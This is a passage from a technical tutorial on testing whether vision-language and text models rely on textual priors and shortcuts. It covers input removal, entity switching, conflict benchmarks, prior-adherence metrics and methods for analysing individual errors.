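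The noun in the question cannot explain most of these errors by itself. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no". Without an image, the two were similar. After the swap, "yes" became more likely relative to "no" than it was without an image. The question was the same, so the rest of the scene must have made the difference. A baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely even if someone has edited the glove out. The models' knowledge of which objects go together contributes to the errors, as it did with the plausible absent objects in HalluScope, but the image has to trigger it.

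Asking about a random absent object in the same edited image is one way to measure the effect of the scene. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 5% of these questions and to 35% of questions about the object that the edit removed. The difference of about 30 percentage points would come from the removed object's connection to the scene, or from traces that the edit left behind. The other 5 points would reflect a general tendency to answer "yes".

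Results also vary between benchmarks. On MME, the mask lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's yes rate from 0.85 to 0.65 and the box lowered it to 0.41, far more than on POPE.

### Step 3: exchange or delete the nouns

Deleting the names from a named entity recognition test would leave nothing to recognise, so researchers replace them instead. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 news test with another and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries, plus one extra set each for China and the United States, and averaged the results. Entity switching keeps the entity type the same, unlike NRB, the test set for name regularity bias, which uses names that suggest the wrong type.

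When the people's names in a test are replaced with others, the surrounding words still show that each name belongs to a person, so a tagger that used this context well would score about the same with any name. BERT's F1 on people's names was 98.2 on the original test, 99.1 with common American names and 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. Its precision hardly changed, but with Vietnamese names its recall fell to 84.2%. An older tagger based on word vectors scored only 37.8 when every person was called "Trinity Washington".

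Agarwal and colleagues also swapped the names of places and organisations, replacing banks with other banks and newspapers with other newspapers so that the text still made sense. In one sentence, the older tagger labelled the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong a person, although the text introduced it as "the Italian newspaper". The mismatch between the Vietnamese name and the word "Italian" may have made the example harder. Such mismatches less easily explain the results for people's names, since people of any origin can appear in the news.

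Replacing a name in a post with a picture can also change the correct location. If a post mentions Kevin Durant beside a photograph of him, replacing his name with "Tom Hale" changes the correct location from a box to "None". The type is still "person", so a tester can compare the types before and after the replacement, but has to correct the locations before comparing them.

Deleting nouns is possible when the task is about a whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this in November 2026 with natural language inference, a text-only task. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after the deletion:

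R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On MNLI, a widely used test with three possible answers per question, the older model RoBERTa scored 87.8% normally and 72.8% without nouns. R is therefore 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%.

Raw accuracy can be misleading here because a model may respond to damaged text by giving the same answer almost every time. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% normally. Its raw accuracy implied an R of only 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by calculating the average score of each answer over all items, then subtracting it from that answer's score on each item. Suppose the scores are log-probabilities:

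| | Implies | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this item | −2.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Average over all items | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Difference | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.4 |

The model's raw answer is "neither", which it favours on most items. The corrected answer is "contradicts", because that answer's score is unusually high for this item. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R to 49%.

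RoBERTa and the seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a test that was written to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the one reasoning model, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it answered only 400 items per task.

MNLI is old and widely available, so the models might have memorised it. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, including cues such as negative words in contradictions, and others avoided the best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on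 the other items. The models could not have memorised the new items, so the cues explain these results better than memorisation does.

As with a blind run, a high score after removal shows that a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it when the full input gives it a better option. With all the words in place, these models scored 93 to 98% on the new items that lacked the usual cues, so they can make the inference properly.

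### Filtering out what text-only models can solve

A researcher can also use blind runs to build a harder test, by removing the items that models solve from the text. Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Text Takes Over*, did this with MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, two datasets of speech with video and audio. The task is to identify the speaker's intent, such as thanking, joking or taunting. Their procedure ensures that no model judges an item it has trained on:

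1. Divide the dataset into five parts.
2. Train three models on three of the parts, using only text, and use the fourth part to decide when to stop. The models were BERT, LLaMA-2-7B and SDIF, a small multimodal model with its video and audio input blanked out.
3. Have the models label the fifth part.
4. Rotate the parts until every item has three predictions.
5. Remove every item that at least two of the three models labelled correctly.

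This removed about 70% of MIntRec and 50% of MIntRec2.0. Mullick and colleagues also dropped intents such as thanking, which had few examples left. Human annotators agreed that the text was the main source of information for over 80% of a sample from each dataset.

A smaller dataset also gives models less to learn from, so the researchers trained them on a random subset of the same size for comparison. The table shows accuracy on MIntRec.

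| Model | Original | Random subset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 70.8 | 67.6 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B, text only | 82.9 | 72.2 | 32.4 |
| SDIF, text, video and audio | 72.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 60.4 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, text and video frames | 59.5 | 63.0 | 52.9 |

The random subset rules out dataset size as the main cause of the drop. But the low scores of BERT and SDIF partly result from the filtering itself, because these two models were used to choose which items to remove. GPT-4o was not, so its results are more informative. Video frames lowered its accuracy by 10 points on the random subset and raised it by 8 on the filtered one. The filtered test has only 108 items, so 8 points is about nine items. On MIntRec2.0, which has 891 items, the frames made no difference on the random subset and added 4.5 points on the filtered one. The filter therefore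 seems to have produced a test on which seeing the speaker helps.

Asadi and colleagues use a simpler filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it left 23 to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Accuracy can fall this low because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using such scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

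### Traps

Guessing distorts filtering as well as mirage scores. If every question in a four-option test required the image, three models guessing independently would each get a quarter of them right, and B-Clean would keep only (3/4)³ = 42% of the questions. The 25% of MMMU-Pro that remained should therefore be compared with 42%, not 100%. One remedy is to run each model three times with the options in different orders, and remove a question only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses would then remove fewer than 2% of the questions.

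A model may also do badly because the altered input is unlike anything in its training, not because it needed the missing part. To reduce this problem, Frank and colleagues replaced the removed parts of a picture with the average of all picture vectors in their data. Even so, their multimodal models did worse without pictures than a text-only BERT trained on the same captions. Testing a multimodal model without pictures can therefore underestimate how much can be predicted from the text alone.

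Different kinds of removal can also give different results. Lan and colleagues let their models answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B gave this answer to 81% of the questions when the image was three-quarters noise, but to none when there was no image. A conclusion is safer if it holds whether the image is missing, blank or wrong.

Removal can be incomplete. Frank and colleagues' models received each picture as a set of overlapping regions, so a larger region could still show the girl after the researchers removed the one drawn around her. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, divides the shared area by the combined area, so it gives a low score when a small region lies inside a large one. If the girl occupies 50 by 50 pixels inside a region of 200 by 200, the score is 2,500/40,000 = 0.06. Frank and colleagues instead divided the shared area by the girl's own area, which gives 2,500/2,500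 = 1, and removed every region that scored above 0.5. When they lowered the threshold and removed more regions, the models did worse.

A model's answer can stay the same while its confidence changes a lot. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for the original image and 70% after the object is masked. It still answers "yes", but the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" has fallen from 4.6 to 0.8. Lan and colleagues found such drops after every change to the object, even though many of the answers stayed the same. A tester who recorded only the answers would conclude that the model had ignored the object. If the probabilities aren't available, a tester can estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times.

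Finally, removing words may change the correct answer. CoLA, one of the text-only tests that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, requires a model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting the nouns makes many correct sentences ungrammatical, so the original label is often wrong. RoBERTa's score fell from 58.8 to 15.3, but this drop is weak evidence that it relies on nouns.

The same problem arises with "Is there a chair in the image?", which makes no sense without its noun. Lan and colleagues avoided this by asking which objects were in the image, which doesn't suggest that a particular object is there, and checking how highly the model ranked the object's name as a possible next word. On 117 images, the name's median rank fell from 85th to 458th after the swap, so this method detected the object's removal.

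## Testing by conflict: measuring how often the prior beats the image

A conflict test makes the text and image disagree, rather than removing part of the input. Scoring the model's answers is easy, but it is harder to ensure that wrong answers come only from the textual prior, and the main benchmarks try to do this in different ways.

### Building a conflict item

1. **Find out what the model expects.** Ma, Zhuang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 list 1,200 common expectations, such as that water flows downward. But models do not all have the same expectations. Agreement between the six models they compared was below 80%. Asked the colour of a dolphin without a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured pink, which was supposed to be the surprising answer. A blind run shows what the tested model itself expects.
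2. **Obtain an image that shows something else.** This can be a photograph of a rare scene, an edited photograph or a generated picture.
3. **Word the question neutrally.** Asking what is unusual about a rose's colour warns the model not to answer "red". Asking the colour of "the green tiger" gives the answer away, and asking the colour of a watermelon leaves it unclear whether the rind or the flesh is meant. Wording can also affect accuracy a lot, so it should be the same in every condition. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, asked different questions about the same 540 images. Qwen3.5-9B got 69.3% of the original questions right, but only 42.0% of those that another model had written from the images alone.
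4. **Have people check the item.** Singla and colleagues had reviewers check the generated answers to the questions written from the images alone, and the reviewers corrected 42.8% of them. Uncorrected, these answers would have penalised models that read the picture properly.

Some tests use a written passage to create the misleading expectation. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) pairs each picture with two nearly identical passages of three to five sentences, one accurate and one with a single false statement. It excludes false answers that would be implausible in the scene. It also reports separate results for 5,969 items that the model answered correctly in all five trials with the accurate passage. This is meant to exclude items that are too hard for the model, but the accurate passage also supports the right answer, so a model could pass without using the picture. Showing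 the picture without a passage would be a better check.

### Three designs

Lee and colleagues built VLind-Bench around the four checks in the Statue of Liberty example. GPT-4 wrote 550 scenes that contradict common sense, and DALL-E 3 drew 12 pictures of each scene that passed a first review. Three graduate students voted on every picture and kept 2,274 of 5,052. Each check has one true and one false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so it cannot pass by always answering "true". The final score is

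score = items that pass all four checks / items that pass the first three

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B each judged the altered pictures correctly on about 21% of all items. On the items where each model had passed the first three checks, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. Much of LLaVA's low score across all items therefore had causes other than a language prior.

The perception check consists only of a question about whether the statue is in the picture and a false statement about something like an umbrella, so a model could pass it without being able to see the sword. Showing the same sword in the hand of an unfamiliar statue would test directly whether the model can make out the sword.

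Ma and colleagues built ViSiP-Bench from 4,500 pictures of rare but real scenes. They took photographs from the web where they could and generated the rest, in styles that include anime and oil painting. Each item has a question with four answer options. The model answers it once without the picture and once with it, using the same prompt, and its answer without the picture counts as its prior.

Two reviewers checked that each picture was clear, but no test checks whether the model can make out the relevant detail. A model may also fall back on its prior when it can't make out that detail, so a perception check like those in VLind-Bench would help.

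*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense. GPT-4.1 described odd scenes, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube, and an image generator drew them. After five people checked the results, 4,698 of 18,000 candidates remained. Each picture has six multiple-choice questions, and the main score counts a picture as correct only if all six answers are right. People scored 96.0%. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025, scored 60.0%, compared with 86.1% on ordinary generated pictures.

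Requiring six correct answers magnifies small differences in per-question accuracy. If the questions were equally hard and the errors independent, a score of 60.0% would correspond to 91.8% accuracy on each question, and 86.1% to 97.5%. But many of the questions do not concern the odd feature. On a selection of questions that do, GPT-4.1 got only 45.0% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

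When Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary pictures with noise, the models still answered over 95% of one type of question correctly. Accuracy may therefore drop on odd pictures partly because the prior stops helping and partly because it misleads. ContraSense cannot separate these effects because its main score does not record whether a wrong answer matched the prior.

### Adherence, filtered accuracy and information gain

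ViSiP-Bench does record this. It first removes the items that a model gets right without the picture, because on those the prior and the picture agree. It then calculates two shares of the remaining items:

prior adherence rate = items on which the model keeps its blind answer / items with a wrong blind answer

filtered accuracy = items on which the model switches to the right answer / items with a wrong blind answer

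Suppose a model answers 40 of 200 items correctly without the pictures. When shown the pictures for the other 160, it keeps its blind answer 64 times, switches to the right answer 80 times and gives a different wrong answer 16 times. Its prior adherence rate is 64/160 = 40% and its filtered accuracy is 80/160 = 50%. If it also gets 38 of the first 40 right with the pictures, its raw accuracy is (80 + 38)/200 = 59%. The raw figure is higher because it includes items on which the prior was right.

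The third measure, visual information gain, shows how far the picture moves the model towards the right answer, even if its final answer does not change. If p_B is the probability that the model gives the right answer without the picture and p_V the probability with it, then

gain = ln[p_V / (1 − p_V)] − ln[p_B / (1 − p_B)]

The published formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the gain is 0.41 − (−2.20) ≈ 2.60, so the odds of the right answer have risen by a factor of about 13.5.

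A large gain does not guarantee a right answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.30, the gain is 8.4, but the model may still prefer its blind answer. Gain measures the effect of the picture, and the other two measures show whether that effect was enough. Calculating gain requires access to the model's probabilities, which Ma and colleagues had only for open models.

The order of the answer options can inflate adherence. In ContraSense, GPT-4.1 chose the third option about 31% more often than an unbiased model would, and the fifth about 37% less often. A model that favours one position may choose it both with and without the picture, which would look like a persistent prior. Reordering the options between the two runs would reduce this problem.

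### Results for 24 models

The table shows Ma and colleagues' results in percentages. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model or family | Prior adherence rate | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5 (2B, 8B, 14B, 38B) | 51.5, 47.2, 38.6, 30.0 | 42.9, 44.6, 53.2, 63.0 |
| InternVL3 (2B, 14B, 38B, 78B) | 62.8, 48.4, 36.8, 37.0 | 30.7, 41.3, 56.5, 61.3 |
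| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B, 32B, 72B) | 63.2, 55.4, 42.8, 37.0 | 28.8, 34.5, 48.9, 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B) | 59.4, 51.1, 42.7 | 33.9, 40.5, 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 55.6, 51.2, 39.3 | 34.2, 39.4, 54.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B, 7B, 72B) | 72.1, 67.1, 59.5 | 21.5, 25.4, 32.0 |

The items seem to trigger strong expectations. Without the pictures, the models got only 22 to 381 of the 4,500 questions right, while random guessing would get about 1,125. These low scores also mean that filtering makes little difference for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 got 39 items right without the pictures, so its raw accuracy can be at most 0.3 points above its filtered accuracy.

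On the filtered items, 81 to 95% of the wrong answers a model gave with the picture, depending on the model, matched the answer it gave without the picture. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third would match. The higher observed share is consistent with an explanation based on priors, although the expected answer may also be the easiest misreading of an unclear detail.

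### Does scale help?

In Ma and colleagues' results, prior adherence usually falls as models get larger, although they conclude that it does not improve with scale. Overall adherence falls at every step up in size in five of the six open families. In the sixth, InternVL3, it rises only between the two largest models, by 0.15 points, and filtered accuracy still improves at that step.

They also write that larger models adhere more strongly to their priors in several categories. But in their detailed results, adherence falls as model size increases in all six categories for every open model family. In science and mathematics, the category with the highest adherence, Qwen2.5-VL's rate falls from 79.1% for the smallest model to 51.2% for the largest.

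The category rates are also inconsistent with the overall rates. GPT-5.5's six category rates average 19.0%, well below its overall rate of 26.0%, while InternVL3.5-2B's average 51.2%, close to its overall rate of 51.5%. No single weighting of the categories would reproduce both overall rates, so the sizes of the category differences are uncertain. Both sets of results still show the same trend with scale.

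The distribution of information gain better supports a weaker version of the claim. Larger models have high gain on more items, but the share of items with low gain does not shrink to match, and in some model families it grows. Some priors may therefore be as hard to shift in a large model as in a small one, even though the large model follows the image more often overall.

In 2024, Lee and colleagues instead concluded that reliance on priors falls as the language model gets larger. InstructBLIP's score rose from 14.6% at 7B to 57.8% at 13B, but LLaVA-NeXT scored 61.1% at 34B and 58.6% at 72B. OmniLMM scored 81.4% with only 12B parameters. Its developers had trained it on human corrections of made-up details, so training can matter more than size.

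An apparent effect of size can also come from missing skills. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested models on software diagrams in which an arrow shows, for example, that "Elephant" is a kind of "Mammal". They built each conflict item by reversing the arrow and keeping the names. In a control version, they replaced the names with initials, so only the arrow indicated the answer.

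On the reversed diagrams, accuracy rose from 21.7% for Qwen3 2B to 80.3% for the 32B version. For InternVL3.5, it fell from 39.1% at 2B to 1.7% at 4B and was only 18.8% at 38B. The drop at 4B is weak evidence that the prior grows with size, because that model got only 12.4% right in the control version, so it could not read the arrows even without meaningful names. The 38B model passed the control, so its low score is better evidence of a prior.

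Scale also helped less on harder diagrams. When Cheng and colleagues added a third class to the reversed diagrams, Qwen3 32B fell to 32.2%, below the 8B version's 44.0%. GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on both the normal and reversed two-class diagrams and 86.1% with the third class.

### Do impossible pictures test perception?

Ma and colleagues object that many earlier tests used impossible scenes, so a wrong answer could reflect either reliance on priors or difficulty in reasoning about the impossible. A model shown a burning ice cube might recognise every part of the picture but answer wrongly because the question could be about either the picture or real ice. It might also infer that the object isn't ice.

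Some results from VLind-Bench support the objection. GPT-4o scored 61.0% on items about weight, compared with 89.8% overall, and OmniLMM scored 0%, compared with 81.4%. A picture can show an object's weight only indirectly, for example by its effect on a scale, so the model has to infer what would follow if the impossible scene were real.

People got all six questions right for 96.0% of the pictures in ContraSense, which answers part of the objection, because it means the pictures usually contain enough information. The same was true of the altered animals discussed earlier, whose legs people could count after a two-second look. But people may be better than models at accepting an impossible scene for the sake of a question, so their scores do not show why a model makes errors.

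The rare but real scenes in ViSiP-Bench avoid most of this problem. A square watermelon, for example, is surprising but physically possible. GPT-5.5 still kept its blind answer on 26.0% of the filtered items, so impossibility cannot fully explain such errors. Generated pictures may look strange to a model even when the scene is possible. Reporting results separately for photographs and generated pictures would show how much this matters.

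Reversed diagrams are another solution. A diagram can clearly show the false claim that a mammal is a kind of elephant, and the rules of the notation determine the right answer.

### Conflict items for named entities

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to names. They kept a picture of an entity but changed its name in the accompanying description to that of another entity of the same type, such as calling the Empire State Building the "Eiffel Tower". They then asked the model to identify the entity and sorted its answers into three groups: the answer it gave without the conflict, the false name, and anything else.

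With multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its original answer 81% of the time and chose the false name 15% of the time. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 48% and 41%. Keeping the original answer is normally right in this test because it came from recognising the picture, whereas in ViSiP-Bench the original answer is the wrong answer the model gave without seeing the image. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models generally kept their original answers more often, which is further evidence that scale helps.

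The answer format also affects the measured rate. GPT-4o mini chose the false name 11% of the time when it was one of the options, but gave it only 2% of the time in open answers. Open answers need clear scoring rules. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) classifies each answer by whether it names the entity shown, names a different one, or commits to none. A conflict test should also record whether a wrong name is the one the text suggested.

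A misleading name can also cause errors simply by adding distracting text. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested for this with 5,111 photographs that contain signs or other text. The benchmark includes four altered versions of each photograph, in which the text is missing, compatible with the location, unrelated to it, or pointing to a different place. Twenty models estimated where each photograph was taken.

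Compared with the versions without text, compatible text reduced the average error by 379 km, while unrelated text increased it by 959 km and conflicting text by 1,577 km. Much of the harm from conflicting text may therefore have come from distraction or confusion. But with conflicting text, every model's estimates also moved closer to the false place on average, and 6.5 to 20.1% of them, depending on the model, were within 50 km of it.

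A test for the Iggy error could combine these methods:

1. Choose people whom the model can recognise, as in the earlier knowledge check.
2. Write three posts for each photograph. For the photograph of Kevin Durant, they could be "Courtside with Kevin Durant", "Courtside with Iggy" and "Courtside tonight". The earlier post about Iggy's album can serve as a further control.
3. Ask who is in the photograph, and record whether the model names Durant, Iggy, someone else or nobody.
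4. Compare the posts. If the model answers "Iggy" for 22 of 100 photographs with the second post and for 2 with the third, the misleading post accounts for about 20 percentage points.

For boxes, the blind answer should always be "None", so it cannot serve as the prior. Instead, the designer has to specify the expected error, which is a box around Durant for the name "Iggy". Each conflict post also needs a matching post that correctly names Durant, and the model should pass only if it gets both right. Otherwise, a model that always answered "None" would get a perfect score on the conflict posts.

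## Case analysis: finding the cause of individual errors

A prior adherence rate measures how often a model keeps its blind answer. The model's reason for keeping it can differ from item to item, so finding the cause requires reading individual errors.

Papers often illustrate shortcuts with a few striking cases, like the Iggy error and others that Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe. These cases show that an error occurs, but not that it is common. Three good examples could come from reading ten errors or ten thousand, and researchers tend to pick the ones that best fit their explanation.

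A random sample of errors can be used to estimate how often an explanation applies. If 20 of 100 sampled errors fit the explanation, the share among all errors is probably between 13 and 29%. If the model gets 10% of all items wrong, this kind of error affects about 2% of items. If none of the 100 errors fit, the true share is probably below 3%.

### Reading a sample of errors

1. Draw the sample at random from all the model's errors, including the dull ones.
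2. Set aside errors that are not the model's fault. These include items with a wrong label and answers that are right but in the wrong form, for which *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) has a separate category.
3. Write down the error categories, with a definition and an example of each, before labelling begins.
4. Have two people label every error separately, without knowing which model made it.
5. For each suspected shortcut, name a result that would prove the suspicion wrong, then run the test.

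Good categories usually come from reading other errors before classifying the ones under study. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models do worse when they receive text as an image. GPT-5.2 described 1,000 random errors and proposed 415 labels. It then went through more errors, while a person approved or rejected every change to the list, until 50 errors in a row required no new label. An expert grouped the labels into a few categories before the researchers classified the 4,195 errors in their main analysis.

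An error can have more than one cause. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels each error with the fault whose correction alone would make the answer right. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) instead allows several labels per error and measures agreement separately for each label.

The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

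Suppose two people label 100 errors, each calls 40 of them "prior", and they agree on 80 errors. By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the errors, so κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.58. Sun and colleagues report κ values of 0.57 to 0.69.

For rare categories, kappa can be near zero even when two people agree on most cases. If each person labels only three of the 100 errors "prior" and they never pick the same one, they still agree on 94, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, found near-zero kappas for several rare labels despite agreement above 93%. For a rare error type, it is more useful to report how many cases both people marked and how many only one did.

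A language model can label some of the errors. *AgentVQA* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify its own errors with access to its earlier reasoning, and checked 100 random classifications by hand. Using that reasoning is convenient but risky, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

The label "prior" is especially hard to assign by reading alone. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* defines prior bias as a plausible answer that fits that type of scene in general and does not depend on the actual image. A reader can judge whether an answer is plausible, but checking whether it depended on the image requires at least a blind run, in which the model gets the same item without the image.

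### From a label to a test

*TACRED Revisited* (2020) offers a good method for finding the cause of errors, developed on a text-only task in which a system identifies how two entities in a sentence are related. The researchers suspected that a third entity of the same type was distracting the systems. To test this, they collected every sentence with such an entity, including those the systems got right, and checked whether the error rate in this group was above average. They then replaced the distracting entity to see whether the wrong answers changed.

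The same method would work for the Iggy error, with the earlier empty-beach check as the comparison. If a model draws false boxes as often for pictures without people as for photographs of someone else, the presence of another person is not the cause, which someone reading only the failures could not discover.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) applies a similar method to images. It starts from questions that GPT-4o got wrong, has people judge whether a misleading cue was responsible, and then creates pairs of scenes with and without the cue. Refuted causes are also worth recording. The reports in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) list both supported and refuted causes of a model's behaviour, each with the edit that tested it and whether the behaviour changed.

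Another way to test a suspected cause is to repair it, but a successful repair can have several explanations. Sun and colleagues concluded from their error analysis that models skip step-by-step reasoning when text is presented as an image. They so trained Qwen3-VL-8B on images paired with the reasoning it had produced from the text version, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. When they trained only the vision encoder and left the language model unchanged, accuracy still rose to 85.3%, so the training may have improved how the model reads the image as well as restoring its reasoning.

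### The women playing soccer

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, break a single error into stages. In their example from September 2026, a photograph shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The model has to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and it answers "volleyball". The researchers ask it further questions about the same photograph:

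1. **Evidence.** Is soccer being played in the image? (Yes.)
2. **Relationships.** Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? (Yes to both.)
3. **Misleading alternatives.** Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? (No to both.)
4. **Decision.** The original sentence with its blank.

A model that fails at stage 1 may not have recognised the soccer at all. One that passes stage 1 but fails stage 2 has recognised the soccer but not who is playing it. A model that passes the first three stages and still writes "volleyball" can apparently get everything it needs from the picture, but did not use that information.

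Fang and colleagues compared two groups of items that the model got wrong without the picture. After seeing the picture, the model kept its wrong answer in the biased cases and corrected it in the unbiased cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with biased cases first.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
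| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |
| Average difference | 9.8 | 10.7 | 33.7 |

The models usually identified the soccer and the women playing it, even in the biased cases. The big difference is at stage 3, and Fang and colleagues conclude that ruling out misleading alternatives is critical. But the stage 3 question, "Are the women playing volleyball?", is almost the same as the original question. A model that has just filled in the blank with "volleyball" will tend to answer yes, so stage 3 may measure the same error twice instead of locating its cause.

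### Rewording the caption

To measure how strongly the text favours the wrong word, Fang and colleagues use a linguistic-prior score:

p_ling = P(blind answer | text) / [P(blind answer | text) + P(right answer | text)]

If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02 without the picture, the score is 0.60/0.62 ≈ 0.97. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.06 and 0.002 would give the same result.

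Across 2,839 captions, wrong completions were more common at higher scores in all five models tested. This pattern follows partly from the formula. When the blind answer is right, the two probabilities are identical and the score is 0.5, so low scores include the items that the text alone can solve.

On items where a model had passed the first three stages, the models completed 89.9 to 95.6% of captions correctly even when the score was 0.99 or higher. This was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower than for scores below 0.99. It was therefore fairly rare for a model to pass all the probes and still give the wrong word.

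For such cases, Fang and colleagues reworded the caption to weaken the prior while keeping the caption's meaning and visual details. One caption read "A girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her __", and the model answered "nose". When they changed "up to her" to "in front of her", the score for "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model answered "face". The picture was the same, and the model still passed the first three stages.

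They built 100 such pairs for each model, keeping only rewordings that met these conditions. They note that the pairs show a weaker prior can accompany a changed answer, but not how often this happens. They also note that the new wording may have had other effects. In one of their examples, moving a phrase to the start of a caption changed the answer from "tube" to "child", although the score for "tube" fell only from 0.95 to 0.87. The text alone still clearly favoured "tube", which suggests that the rewording had some other effect. A useful control would reword each caption just as heavily without weakening the prior. If the answers changed as often, the weaker prior would not explain the changes.

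### Do yes/no probes show what the model did?

Fang and colleagues do not claim that a model works through their four stages. Each probe is a new prompt, which may change how the model processes the picture. The probe "Is soccer being played in the image?" also contains the word "soccer", which the original caption did not, so a model might detect soccer only because the question mentions it.

A tendency to answer "yes" can distort the results further. The right answer is "yes" at the first two stages and "no" at the third, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA and Qwen models with ordinary fine-tuning favour "yes" even when the right answer is "no". This may be why the models in the table got only 53 to 61% right at stage 3 even in the unbiased cases, where they had completed the caption correctly. The tendency alone would not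 explain the gap between biased and unbiased cases, because the same model answered both.

A model's yes/no answer can also contradict its own explanation. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tested a model by asking whether an odd picture showed a normal scene, before and after reducing the attention that the model's later layers gave to its system prompt. The answer changed from yes to no, but both explanations described the scene in terms such as "not typical". Asking an open question alongside each probe is therefore useful.

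Examining a model's internal vectors can help find the cause of an error without asking the model another question. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pictures of things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and measured how much each model's vectors differed between the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. If the models answered "yellow" because they had missed the colour, the difference should have been much smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Depending on the model, it was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large for right answers as for wrong ones. A simple classifier could also read the colour from the early layers about equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

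They then replaced the vectors partway through the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. In the nine models tested this way, 60 to 84% of the answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the image vectors had most or all of this effect, while replacing only the text vectors had almost none.

The experiment changed only answers that the models had originally got right, so it shows where the colour information travels but doesn't explain the wrong answers. Together with the first result, though, it makes it believable that many colour errors occur when a model detects the colour but doesn't use it. The models were mostly small and are now old, and colour is easy to detect. Recognising a particular person or building is harder because the model also has to connect the visual information with a name.

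### Not seeing and not knowing

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a palace in Shenyang, is asked which city the palace is in, and answers "Beijing". The model may have been unable to make out the building, or mistaken it for the Forbidden City. It may also have recognised the palace but lacked the information about where it is. A textual prior could produce the same answer, since Beijing is a likely guess for any Chinese palace.
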